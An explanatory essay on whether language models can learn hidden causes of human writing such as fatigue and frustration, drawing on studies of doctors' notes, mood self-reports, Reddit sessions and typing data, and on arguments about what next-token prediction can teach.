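# Can language models learn the hidden causes of human writing, such as fatigue and frustration?

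## What it means to model a writer's hidden state

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by having it predict enormous amounts of writing, most of it by people. That writing depends partly on causes the writers often don't mention, such as tiredness and frustration. Statisticians call these hidden causes "latent variables." For example, a person who has been awake for twenty hours makes more mistakes than they would after a night's sleep, and someone whose printer keeps jamming writes a different email than they would if it worked.

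Whether a model can learn causes such as fatigue and frustration from text alone depends a lot on what counts as learning them. Two people who disagree about whether a model "models fatigue" may well mean different things by the phrase.

### Next-token training and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). At each position in a training text, the model receives the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech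 and Language Processing*, call this training self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

Training reduces the model's loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, one in eight gives three bits, and one in a thousand gives about ten. The average loss over a long text measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

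A model's loss can be measured in the same bits as file sizes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains the connection, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication. A code that gives short codewords to the tokens the model gives high probability needs, on average, as many bits per token as the model's loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. This minimum is the entropy of the text, and it is above zero because nobody's next word is fully predictable.

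In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured 80 models this way on newly published text, to limit the chance that the models had already trained on it. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, and in English a byte is roughly one letter. Gemma-4-31B, the best model in their main comparison, needed about 0.60 bits per byte for news and 0.73 for fiction. The smallest model there, with half a billion parameters, needed 0.83 and 1.04. So current models predict ordinary prose very well, but these scores don't show how.

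### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has only learned to predict text, and most people never use one. Developers usually train the base model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human preferences between rival answers. Many models are also trained to reason step by step. The result is a post-trained model, such as the assistant behind a chatbot.

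The difference between base and post-trained models matters here because post-training makes a model's writing less like typical human writing. In the 2026 paper *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, both kinds of model continued the same human-written openings. The post-trained models' continuations shared less wording with a large index of human text than the base models' did.

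Post-training also tends to make models worse at predicting behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. Post-trained models nearly always did worse than the base models they came from. The average effects were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap has grown, for example from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Less varied answers can't fully explain the gap, because the post-trained models' single most likely answer also agreed with people's less often than the base models' did.

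Further training does not always have this effect; it depends on what the training targets. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human behaviour in experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside that training. Base models are therefore the cleaner test of what text prediction alone can teach, although it is much easier to ask an assistant directly about tiredness.

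### A toy writer

Suppose a writer is tired in 20% of documents and rested in the other 80%, and the state doesn't change within a document. The writer mistypes each word with a probability of 1% when rested and 2% when tired, independently of the other words. Tiredness changes nothing else. The model receives the words, including the typos, but is not told whether the writer was tired.

Real fatigue presumably does more than double the typos, but the toy case has the feature that matters, which is that something outside the text changes the odds inside it. The probability of the next word then breaks into two parts:

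P(next word | text so far) = P(tired | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, tired) + P(rested | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, rested)

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the general version for conversation. Their hidden variable covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, and human text is a mixture over all the states its authors might have been in. Training scores only the left side of the equation, with no separate reward for working out the right side. People disagree about whether a network gets the left side right by computing something like the right side.

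The same text can be described with or without a hidden context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the example of a scene in a bar. One description is that distant words depend on each other, so "bar" on the first page makes "beer" more likely on the third. The other is that the document has a hidden context, friends in a bar, which makes "beer" and "wine" more likely throughout. The paper adopts the second description as a modelling choice.

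Earlier text should help a model predict later text, and it does. In long scientific papers, Tan and colleagues found that three mid-sized models needed 0.10 to 0.14 fewer bits per byte to predict text deep in the document than text near its start. Topic and notation probably account for most of the improvement. The measurement cannot separate their effects from those of the author's habits, let alone the author's state that day.

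### Four senses of modelling

**Matching** is the least demanding sense. A model matches human writers if it is about as likely as they are to produce any given text. Similarly, a forger can accurately copy an old man's shaky signature even though the forger's own hand is steady and he may not know whether age, drink or illness caused the shake.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language model as perfect if and only if its distribution over word sequences is identical to the human one. Because the definition covers sequences, matching the average frequency of typos is not enough. A model that scattered typos evenly through every document at the average rate, 1.2%, would produce the right total but not the variation between documents.

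Kang and colleagues checked for matching by comparing the probability a model gives to real human replies with the probability it gives to replies it generated itself. The two should be about equal if the model has captured how people reply in conversation. Base models came close to this, but instruction-tuned models gave their own replies very high probability and human replies much lower probability. Passing the check is necessary for matching but not sufficient, because a useless model that gave every token the same probability would also pass.

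Matching human writing also doesn't show how a model produces it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that converses like an adult just by looking up a stored answer to everything an interrogator might ask. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than this, because they blend patterns from their training text into new text. But they still treat Blockhead as the hypothesis to rule out, and think that doing so takes evidence from inside the model as well as good output.

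To track a hidden cause, a model must hold an internal estimate of it and use that estimate to predict the text. Similarly, a doctor reading a patient's letter might notice dropped words and unfinished sentences and conclude that the patient is exhausted, though the doctor could not necessarily forge the letter. In the toy case, a tracking model would contain some quantity that rises as typos accumulate, and its predictions would depend on that quantity.

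*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another set, and some believe everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads a variable off a network's internal activity, then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from a point early in the article, which shows that the activity contained an estimate of the author's type. To test whether the network used this estimate, Andreas set the internal activity at the start of an article to the average for the first kind of author, and the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

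The result is clear, but the case is easy, because a few statements are nearly enough to identify who wrote an encyclopedia article. Tiredness is harder to infer. Rested writers make typos too, so a single typo is very weak evidence of it. Kang and colleagues also warn that base models may lose track of some of a person's internal state over a long conversation.

**Causal modelling** is the ability to predict correctly how the text would differ if somebody changed its cause, for instance by letting the writer sleep first. A physiologist who has this ability without the others knows exactly how a nap affects error rates, but might fail to notice the fatigue in an exhausted patient's letter.

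Modeling a hidden cause differs from tracking it because it requires distinguishing observation from intervention. A page without typos is some evidence that its writer was rested. If a spell-checker removed the typos, the page looks the same, but the writer is as tired as before. A model that has only learned which things go together would not obviously treat the two pages differently, while a model of the cause should. The encyclopedia experiment does not test this because Andreas intervened on the network's activity, which shows how the network uses its estimate. An intervention on the author would change the author's own state, for example by having them sleep.

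Language models are trained on physiology textbooks as well as emails by tired people. A model might therefore state correctly that sleep reduces errors, yet predict the same typos whether or not the text mentions that the writer has just slept. Whether this counts as causal modelling depends on whether the test uses the model's answers to questions or its predictions of text. The prediction test is harder and more relevant to modelling a tired writer.

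**Undergoing** means that the model itself is in a state that works as fatigue or frustration works in people. An exhausted person undergoes fatigue, though they may misjudge how tired they are and be unable to describe what it does to their prose. The definition leaves aside whether the state feels like anything. Evidence of fatigue would be a state that builds up with effort, makes performance worse and goes away with rest. A convincingly tired letter is not evidence of fatigue, since a model can write one as the first task of a conversation. Millière and Buckner point out that a deployed model's parameters stay fixed while it generates text. Any candidate for fatigue in a standard model would therefore have to lie in the activity that a long conversation produces.

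In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. They suggest that this happens because the underlying model predicts what a human in the assistant's position would express. If so, the model is accurately portraying a frustrated character, but it is still unclear whether anything in the model works as frustration does.

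Of these four senses, matching and tracking are the hardest to distinguish. Matching human text is different from tracking the writer's hidden state, but a model that matched human text almost perfectly over whole documents might have to keep something like an estimate of that state to do so.

### Fatigue and frustration are different problems

Fatigue builds up over hours. Writers seldom mention it, and it probably acts by changing many small probabilities at once, as in the toy case. Its cause, such as a night shift or a new baby, usually doesn't appear in the text either.

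Frustration can begin within a sentence. It is a response to an obstacle, which the text often describes, such as a refund that never came or code that fails again after a fix. People also say that they are frustrated, swear, or switch to capitals. A model can therefore learn from many examples that contain the trigger, the feeling and its effect on the wording, so frustration looks easier to learn than fatigue. A related experiment offers some support. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Reviewers express their opinions openly, as frustrated people can, although an opinion of a product is not a mood.

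If a writer is tired for a whole document, every word adds a little evidence, whereas a flash of irritation may be over in two lines. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) tested how well representations from language models predict psychological measures over shorter and longer periods. Valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant someone's mood is, was easier to predict as an average over a longer period than document by document, while the reverse was true for empathy. Neither measure is fatigue or frustration, so these results suggest at most that longer-lasting states are neither always easier nor always harder to predict than brief ones.

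A model could therefore plausibly track frustration well and fatigue badly, so a result about one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

### The two arguments

Both sides of the dispute can cite Resnik, who writes that a model can approximate people's text without having the same hidden process, but that it would be "shocking" if models as good as the current ones had not captured important aspects of that process.

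Tired people write measurably different text, so a model that estimates tiredness will predict that text better. Training rewards better prediction even if no one has labeled the cause. Andreas expects models to represent an author's beliefs and goals "for the same reason, and in the same way" as they come to represent grammar, and mentions emotion as one of the further variables behind real text.

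The argument against models learning hidden states such as fatigue is that training scores only the probabilities of words, and different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. A model could learn to write exactly as tired people do without acquiring whatever makes them write that way.

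## What traces fatigue and frustration leave in text

A model that learns only from text can learn about a writer's tiredness only if tiredness changes the text, and subtle changes are harder to learn. Some of the best evidence comes from hospital doctors, whose employers record when they work.

### Notes from tired doctors

Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, studied the notes from 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2010 and 2012. *Nature Communications* published the final version in July 2025. The 60 physicians who wrote the notes worked runs of shifts separated by several days off, so a patient arriving on a given day might see a doctor on their fifth day of work that week or one just back from a week off.

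Hsu and colleagues used workload as a stand-in for fatigue because nobody had asked the doctors how tired they were. They compared notes by doctors who had worked at least 5 of the last 7 days, including the current day, with notes by doctors on their first shift in 7 days. This gave them 44,556 notes, half from each group. They trained a classifier on 32,784 of these and tested it on the other 11,772, with no patient appearing in both sets.

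The classifier used summary features of each note rather than the words themselves. These included the note's length, its reading grade level, and the share of words that were medical terms or that expressed anger, certainty or insight ("think", "believe"). They also included how predictable the note was to GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers had trained further on notes from the same hospital. Logistic regression converted a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the doctor had a heavy workload. More complicated classifiers did not perform clearly better in early trials.

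Predictability was the most informative feature. GPT-2 could more easily guess the next word in notes by doctors with heavy workloads. These doctors also used fewer insight words, wrote "I" less often, and used more words of certainty, such as "clear" and "never". Their sentences were slightly simpler, and they used slightly more anger words. All these differences are small. Even predictability had a correlation of only 0.09 with workload, so workload accounts for less than 1% of its variation.

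The toy writer from the previous section made more typos when tired, which would make the text harder to predict. The doctors' notes became easier to predict with fatigue, although none of the features counted typos.

### What an AUC of 60% means

On the test notes, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 60.1%. This means that, given one random note from each group, the classifier has a 60.1% chance of giving the higher score to the note by the doctor with the heavy workload. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The classifier sorted 57.2% of the notes into the correct group. A baseline that used only the patient's reason for coming in did no better than chance.

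An AUC of 60% is a weak signal. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, their averages would be about 0.36 standard deviations apart and the curves would overlap by about 86%. The toy writer would be much easier to detect, because counting typos alone would give an AUC of about 85% in a note of 328 words, the average length at this hospital.

So a hospital could not use this classifier to tell whether a particular doctor was tired on a particular night. But a weak signal can still be reliable over thousands of notes, and language models train on far more text than that. A model that read the notes themselves might also do better than 60%, since this classifier is simple and uses only a short list of features.

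Hsu and colleagues gave 1,000 pairs of notes to Vicuna-7B, a language model, and asked it directly which doctor seemed more fatigued. It reached an AUC of 53.5%. Vicuna-7B was small even for 2023, and privacy rules kept the notes on the hospital's own limited computers, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

The link between the classifier's scores and workload looks real, because higher scores still went with more days worked when a separate analysis compared each doctor's notes with other notes by the same doctor. This comparison matters because the same 60 doctors wrote both the training notes and the test notes. If the doctors who tend to work many days in a row also write formulaically, the 60% could come from recognising the doctors rather than their workload.

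### Whether the trace comes from fatigue

Workload is not the same thing as fatigue. A doctor can sleep badly before the first shift of the week, or feel fine after the fifth. Hsu and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier better than its AUC suggests. Suppose that a doctor's true fatigue is the sum of two parts, one from workload and one from everything else, such as a sick child or a hard shift. If the notes reflect only the sum, a classifier that looks for workload will end up estimating the sum. In the simplest version of their model, the estimate is:

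estimated workload = [variance of workload ÷ (variance of workload + variance of other causes)] × (workload + other causes)

For instance, if the two parts vary equally, the estimate is half of true fatigue. A doctor who slept badly before a first shift would get a high score, which would count as an error when checked against the work schedule even though the doctor was tired.

The errors could also just be noise, so the researchers checked whether the score rose in other tiring situations that they had not used in training. It was higher for patients who arrived between 1 and 6 a.m., when only the overnight doctor was taking new patients. It was also higher when the doctor's shifts had started at irregular times that week, and it rose with the number of patients the doctor had already seen on the shift.

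Higher scores also went with worse decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. Such tests are expensive and sometimes invasive, so a good doctor orders them for patients likely to need them. Hsu and colleagues measured the yield, the share of tests that come back positive. According to the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?*, the yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. The preprint put it at 18%, based on 1,017 tested patients. That estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1% to about 35%.

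There are other possible explanations for these results, and they do better against some of the findings than others.

Doctors at the end of a long week might get, or choose, easier patients, whose notes might be more generic. Hsu and colleagues found no relationship between workload and patients' age, sex or race. Of the 154 reasons for a visit, 10 differed significantly with workload, and chance alone would produce about 8. So the mix of patients probably doesn't explain the link between workload and generic notes, unless the patients differed in something the hospital didn't record, such as the severity of their symptoms.

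The check covers only workload, so it is less reassuring about the other results. People who come to an emergency room at 3 a.m. may differ from people who come at 3 p.m., even with the same complaint. Differences between patients could also explain the heart-attack result, since a patient with vague symptoms could get both a generic note and a negative test, even from a well-rested doctor. The number of days worked, which is much closer to random from the patient's point of view, did not predict the yield.

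The score also varies with the patient's race or ethnicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, notes about Black patients scored 0.012 higher than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients 0.020 higher, although their doctors had not worked more. Both differences are larger than the 0.005 added by the overnight shift. Hsu and colleagues suggest that doctors may engage less with some patients in a way that resembles fatigue. If so, the score measures disengagement, and tiredness is only one cause of it.

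**Haste.** A doctor who has already seen many patients may be hurrying because the waiting room is full, which could explain why the score rises during a shift. Haste explains the effect of the previous week's workload less well, since hurried notes should be shorter and note length had almost no correlation with workload (−0.01). Haste may also be one of the ways fatigue affects doctors, in which case it isn't really a competing explanation.

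**Templates and habit.** Doctors can reuse their own stock phrases, which would make notes more predictable. The researchers removed the text that the hospital's system generated at the beginning and end of each note, but this would not remove a doctor's own boilerplate. A doctor on a fifth shift may also be back in the routine. Such practice could explain the effects of both workload and patients already seen. It could even explain the effect of irregular start times, because a doctor on the first shift in a week has only one start time and so no variation, but it would not explain the overnight result.

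Fatigue remains the simplest explanation because it fits all of these patterns. But each pattern has at least one plausible alternative explanation, and no one measured sleepiness directly. Hsu and colleagues use "fatigue" as shorthand for a group of states that includes reduced attention and engagement. A language model could use these patterns to predict notes without identifying which of these causes produced them.

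### Notes that look tired without a tired writer

Hsu and colleagues also ran their classifier on notes written by a language model. The model's notes scored 74% higher on predicted fatigue than the doctors' notes.

The preprint's abstract gives this figure as 17%, which the preprint doesn't explain. Its main text already has 74%, so the change doesn't seem to come from a new experiment. According to the appendix, the researchers had a language model write the section on the history of the patient's illness for 1,471 real notes. The doctors' original sections scored 66% below the average. The model's sections scored 8% above it when the model picked each word at random according to its own probabilities, which makes a gap of 74 points. When the model always picked the most probable next word, its sections scored 189% above the average.

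These percentages are probably hundredths of a standard deviation, because the score is a probability that averages about one half and so cannot rise 189% above its average. If so, "74% higher" means higher by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is still much more than the difference between day and night shifts.

The University of Chicago account attributes the notes to "popular AI language models", but the only model the preprint names as a writer is the further-trained GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. A further-trained GPT-2 also measured how predictable the notes were. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so a high score was almost inevitable. The experiment doesn't show how a current assistant's notes would score, especially if a different model measured their predictability.

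It does show that a surface marker of fatigue can appear without fatigue. GPT-2's notes resembled those of overworked doctors because both were predictable, though for different reasons. The notes also aren't evidence that GPT-2 had learned how tired doctors write. A model that matched human notes, in the first of the four senses, would produce sections with about the same range of scores as the real ones. GPT-2's sections scored much higher, so their resemblance to tired doctors' writing came from a failure to match human notes.

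### Mood, stress and frustration

Researchers have no record like a shift schedule to tell them when a writer was likely to be frustrated. To study states like frustration, they usually ask people how they feel and then test whether a model can predict their answers from something they wrote.

*Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations* (Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) used 10,108 short texts by 120 American service workers. Three times a day, for up to six two-week periods, a phone app asked the workers to describe how they felt in two or three sentences. The workers also rated their mood and energy, and sometimes their stress. The researchers then fitted simple linear predictors to the internal activity of a range of language models as the models processed the texts.

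The best predictions correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.65 for how pleasant their mood was, 0.58 for daily stress, and 0.40 for arousal, meaning how energetic someone feels. Stress is probably the closest of these to frustration, and arousal the closest to fatigue. This supports the previous section's suggestion that frustration is easier to learn than fatigue, although a correlation of 0.40 is still well above zero.

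*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* found a similar gap. Its best correlation was 0.36 for arousal in single texts and 0.70 for distress in a different set of essays, which people wrote in response to news articles. An upsetting article, like the refund that never came, is a visible trigger.

Newer models do better on arousal. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, gave GPT-5 similar texts by service workers, along with examples of other texts and their ratings. The correlations were 0.67 for pleasantness and 0.55 for arousal. The arousal correlation came mostly from people whose earlier texts and ratings the model had. That makes sense, because a short, flat message is a sign of tiredness only if the person's messages are normally long and lively.

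The same researchers also tried to forecast how a person's mood would change by the next entry. In this small dataset, the text helped little with that task, although it was a good guide to the writer's current state. A baseline that used only the person's previous rating reached correlations of 0.62 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. When the baseline also received a representation of the text from an older language model, the correlations fell to 0.43 and 0.41. Hryhoryeva and colleagues submitted a system for this task that used no text.

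These results probably overstate what a model could learn from ordinary writing, because in most of these studies someone had asked the writers how they felt. Doctors' notes and work emails are written for other purposes. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used text closer to ordinary writing. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to identify the emotions in the same posts.

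Neither the people nor the models identified the authors' emotions well. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when emotions are missed or wrongly named. The models averaged 0.40, human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author 0.32, and other human readers 0.28. The models found about half of the emotions the authors had marked, but most of the emotions they named were not on the author's list. Some of the mismatch may come from the authors, who were labelling posts up to a year old, but a reader's impression of a text is clearly a poor substitute for the writer's own report.

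Most emotion datasets contain readers' labels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained on observers' labels and found that they did worse at predicting people's own reports. The models did much better on material that seemed personally significant to the speaker. Next-word training doesn't need such labels, but it also doesn't check a model's estimate of a writer's mood against the writer's own account.

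There is less direct evidence on sleep. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) compared sleep data from students' wearable devices with short texts the students wrote about their concerns. Students who used more sadness words had less deep sleep that week. The study found no significant link between the texts and how long the students slept, which is what we would most want a model of tiredness to infer.

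### Long sessions on Reddit

If people write differently as they tire, their writing should also change within a single sitting. In *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016) looked for this change in about 40 million comments from April 2015. They grouped a user's comments into one session if the gaps between them were no longer than an hour.

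Comments got worse over a session on all four measures. Each comment was about 2% shorter than the one before, and later comments used simpler language, attracted fewer replies and received lower scores from other users. In sessions of ten comments, the average score fell by about 0.3 points with each comment. The decline disappeared when the researchers shuffled the comments within each session, so it depends on the order in which people wrote them.

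Fatigue is a plausible cause, since overworked doctors also used simpler language in their notes. Singer and colleagues leave the cause open and mention boredom and a deliberate decision to spend less effort as alternatives. The structure of Reddit could also contribute, because someone might start a session with a long comment on an article and then write short replies to people who disagree. The study did not separate comments on a post from replies further down the thread.

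A comment's position in a session is worked out from its timestamp and its author's name, and a model's training data may include neither. If the comment appears there by itself, the model could detect that it is short and simple, but not that it was the user's ninth that evening.

### What finished text leaves out

Text loses more than its timestamps before it reaches a model. Much of the evidence of tiredness is in the process of writing, and little of it remains in the finished text.

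In *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed 366 first-year doctors in the United States for two months. The doctors' phones recorded how fast they typed and how often they pressed delete, but not what they wrote. Wearable devices recorded their sleep. Across 45,042 typing sessions, speed peaked about seven and a half hours after waking. After about fifteen hours awake, it had fallen to a tenth of a standard deviation below each doctor's own average. People in laboratory tests of alertness begin to miss more signals after a similar time awake. The effect on typing speed is small, and published text contains no trace of it, because a sentence looks the same however long it took to type.

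Tired writers are more likely to make typing mistakes, but they correct many of them. In *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues (2020) recorded the typing of 22 university employees for six weeks. Over two hours of continuous typing, the backspace key's share of all keystrokes rose by about 1.6 percentage points. The employees corrected more errors in both the morning and the afternoon, but slowed down only in the afternoon. A reader of the finished documents would not have seen the slower typing or the errors that the employees had successfully corrected.

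Deletions are an ambiguous sign even for someone who can see them. Among the doctors Fang and colleagues followed, about 7% of taps were deletions, and this rate barely changed with time awake. People delete words to improve sentences as well as to fix typos, and phones correct some typos automatically.

Keystrokes can carry a much stronger signal than words. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2015) studied 14 people in the groggy state after waking. A classifier detected the grogginess from how long they held down each key, with an AUC above 90%. The comparison with the 60% from doctors' notes is loose, because the researchers deliberately induced the grogginess, whereas the doctors were at most tired from an ordinary week of work.

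Abandoned drafts are also missing from the final text. A frustrated customer may write an angry email, delete it and send a polite one. An exhausted writer may stop and finish the next morning, so one document contains both tired and rested writing with nothing to mark the change. Editors and spell-checkers remove more evidence. Few documents mention how many hours the writer slept, which is one of the most useful facts to know.

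## The argument that fatigue is no harder to learn than other hidden structure

Nobody labels the nouns and verbs in a language model's training text, yet models learn grammar very well. Perhaps they can learn to recognise tired writing in the same way. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Tiredness leaves a statistical trace in text.
2. A model that uses the trace has a lower loss.
3. Given enough data and capacity, training finds whatever lowers the loss.
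4. When one cause leaves many scattered traces, the cheapest way to use them all is to represent the cause.
5. Fatigue does not differ in any important way from grammar, topic, dialect or an author's beliefs, which models also learn without labels.

The best-known versions of the argument are about minds in general rather than fatigue, and two come from a dispute about another topic.

### Versions of the argument

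Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the boldest version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether next-token prediction could only match human performance, he replied that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He said that people behave as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". He was claiming that this is possible in principle, which could be true even if no existing model has deduced a feeling from text.

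In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that predicting text is harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. The page's author only had to multiply. To predict the primes, a model has to factor each product, which is much harder. Fatigue has the same asymmetry on a smaller scale, because a tired person can write like one without trying, while a model has to infer the fatigue from the words.

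Yudkowsky argued against the view that training on human text limits a model to human ability. One critic agreed with his conclusion but rejected his reasoning, because the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a learner will achieve. For example, people can't predict lottery numbers, even though they would gain a lot from doing so. The critic also divided human errors into random ones, which are just as unpredictable, and systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by emulating the process that produces them. A tired writer's typos are partly random and partly systematic. No model could foresee exactly which word the writer will mistype, but a model could learn that typos have become more common.

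Andreas makes the argument more carefully. In this account, people form an intention to communicate something based on their beliefs and desires, and that intention produces their words. The training data contains only the words. To plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model must estimate what else a person would believe if they thought root vegetables had feelings. Few training texts can have covered this directly, so the model must generalise from how other authors' beliefs go together. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author's state, which is much weaker than Sutskever's claim.

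### Whether the trace helps prediction

There is decent evidence for premise 1. Overworked doctors write slightly more predictable notes, and Reddit users write shorter and simpler comments as a session goes on, although fatigue may not be the only reason in either case.

Premise 2 requires a trace that helps to predict later text, because otherwise the trace doesn't lower the loss. A rambling last sentence may reveal that the writer was exhausted, but no text follows it for the model to predict.

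The trace must also give the model information it doesn't already have. Tiredness changes only the toy writer's rate of typos, so a model that estimates that rate would predict the text as well as one that estimates how tired the writer is, and it would be hard to tell which of the two a given model was doing. The difference matters only if tiredness has several effects, as it probably does in real writers. Typos in the first paragraph could then help predict muddled reasoning in the fifth.

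In principle, knowing more about a writer cannot raise the lowest loss a model could reach. Premise 2 therefore holds as long as tiredness affects later text in some way the model could not otherwise predict, though the reduction in loss may be very small.

### Whether training finds it

Training pushes a model towards better predictions but may not make them perfect. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them, but probably not the exact process.

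In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter describe the worry that a model trained to imitate people might learn to plan better than they do, because doing something in the best possible way is often a simpler concept than doing it as a human would. The equivalent for fatigue would be a model that learns how people write when they are alert and treats everything else as noise.

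Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor has to account for all of its training data. Human planning is "a bit lazy", so a model that predicted perfect plans would keep making errors, and training would correct it. Similarly, a model that treated every writer as rested would make slightly worse predictions whenever the writer was tired. Their paper is about whether AI systems that imitate people could cause human extinction, but this part of the reasoning also applies to fatigue. It is more convincing for large, frequent errors than for small ones, because correcting a faint error about tiredness competes with thousands of other improvements that would lower the loss by more.

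Andreas is less confident about training. Researchers spent decades trying to make programs discover grammar from unlabelled sentences. They found that programs learning hidden variables this way often settle on the wrong values, especially when the programs' assumptions don't fit the data or when several candidates fit the data equally well. Large language models have since learned grammar, which is encouraging, but grammar leaves a much stronger signal than fatigue does.

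A language model may also be unable to imitate some human processes, however much text it trains on. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that learning over weeks or months is one of them. As a person studies linear algebra, their brain changes, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week is easy in the fifth. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it processes a prompt. In the comments, Byrnes predicts that a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed could not master the subject from textbooks in its prompt. Some commenters disagree, because a model can write notes to itself and build on them.

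Even if Byrnes is right, fatigue seems easier to learn. To follow a writer who tires over ten pages, a model might need to track little more than one slowly rising number. So if premise 3 fails for fatigue, it is probably because the signal in the text is too weak rather than because the model lacks capacity.

### One variable or many rules

Suppose tiredness makes four things more common: typos, short sentences, repetition, and points that the writer starts but never finishes. A model could learn a separate rule for each of the six pairs, for example that typos make repetition more likely. Alternatively, it could have one internal quantity, "tired", which rises when any of the four appears and makes all of them more likely. This needs only four links, one for each.

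Saving two rules hardly matters, but the saving grows quickly with the number of markers. Twenty markers form 190 pairs but need only 20 links to a shared cause. The shared variable also combines weak evidence. A single typo or repeated phrase is very weak evidence of fatigue, but several different kinds of slip on one page are stronger evidence.

Millière and Buckner explain the idea in terms of compression. Someone memorizing the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 can learn it by rote or just remember that these are prime numbers, which is more efficient and also gives the next number. They suggest that the most efficient compression of a text may likewise encode the hidden variables that produced it. The variables they list are the author's beliefs, communicative intentions and knowledge of syntax, so applying the idea to fatigue extends their argument.

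Training directly rewards good predictions, though, not compact explanations, and a network can sometimes predict well by memorising. Millière and Buckner mention experiments in which networks memorised the right answers for huge numbers of examples with random labels, where there was no rule to find. A language model has less room to do this. The largest version of Llama 2, for instance, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, almost 30 per parameter, so it could not have stored most of the text word for word.

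A model could also estimate a separate rate for each marker, with no pairwise rules and no variable for tiredness. Typos would then predict more typos, and repetition more repetition. This would capture much of the benefit, because writers who have just made typos tend to make more, but typos would not predict repetition. Researchers could therefore look for a shared variable by adding typos to the start of a text and checking whether the model then gives a higher probability to repetitive continuations.

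Even if language models learned a shared variable, it might not represent fatigue. The same slips become more common when people hurry, drink or stop caring, so the easiest variable to learn might be closer to carelessness. The fatigue score from the doctors' notes is similarly ambiguous, since it was higher on overnight shifts but also for some groups of patients whose doctors had not worked more. Premise 4 is therefore a good reason to expect some shared variable, but a weaker reason to expect one that represents fatigue.

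### Whether fatigue is like grammar

Premise 5 gives the argument most of its force, because models have learned a lot that nobody labelled. According to Millière and Buckner, some linguists held that no amount of text could teach a learner a language's syntax without built-in knowledge of grammar. Language models start with no such knowledge, yet they almost always write grammatical sentences. That precedent is a reason for caution about claims that text alone could never teach a model about some other hidden structure.

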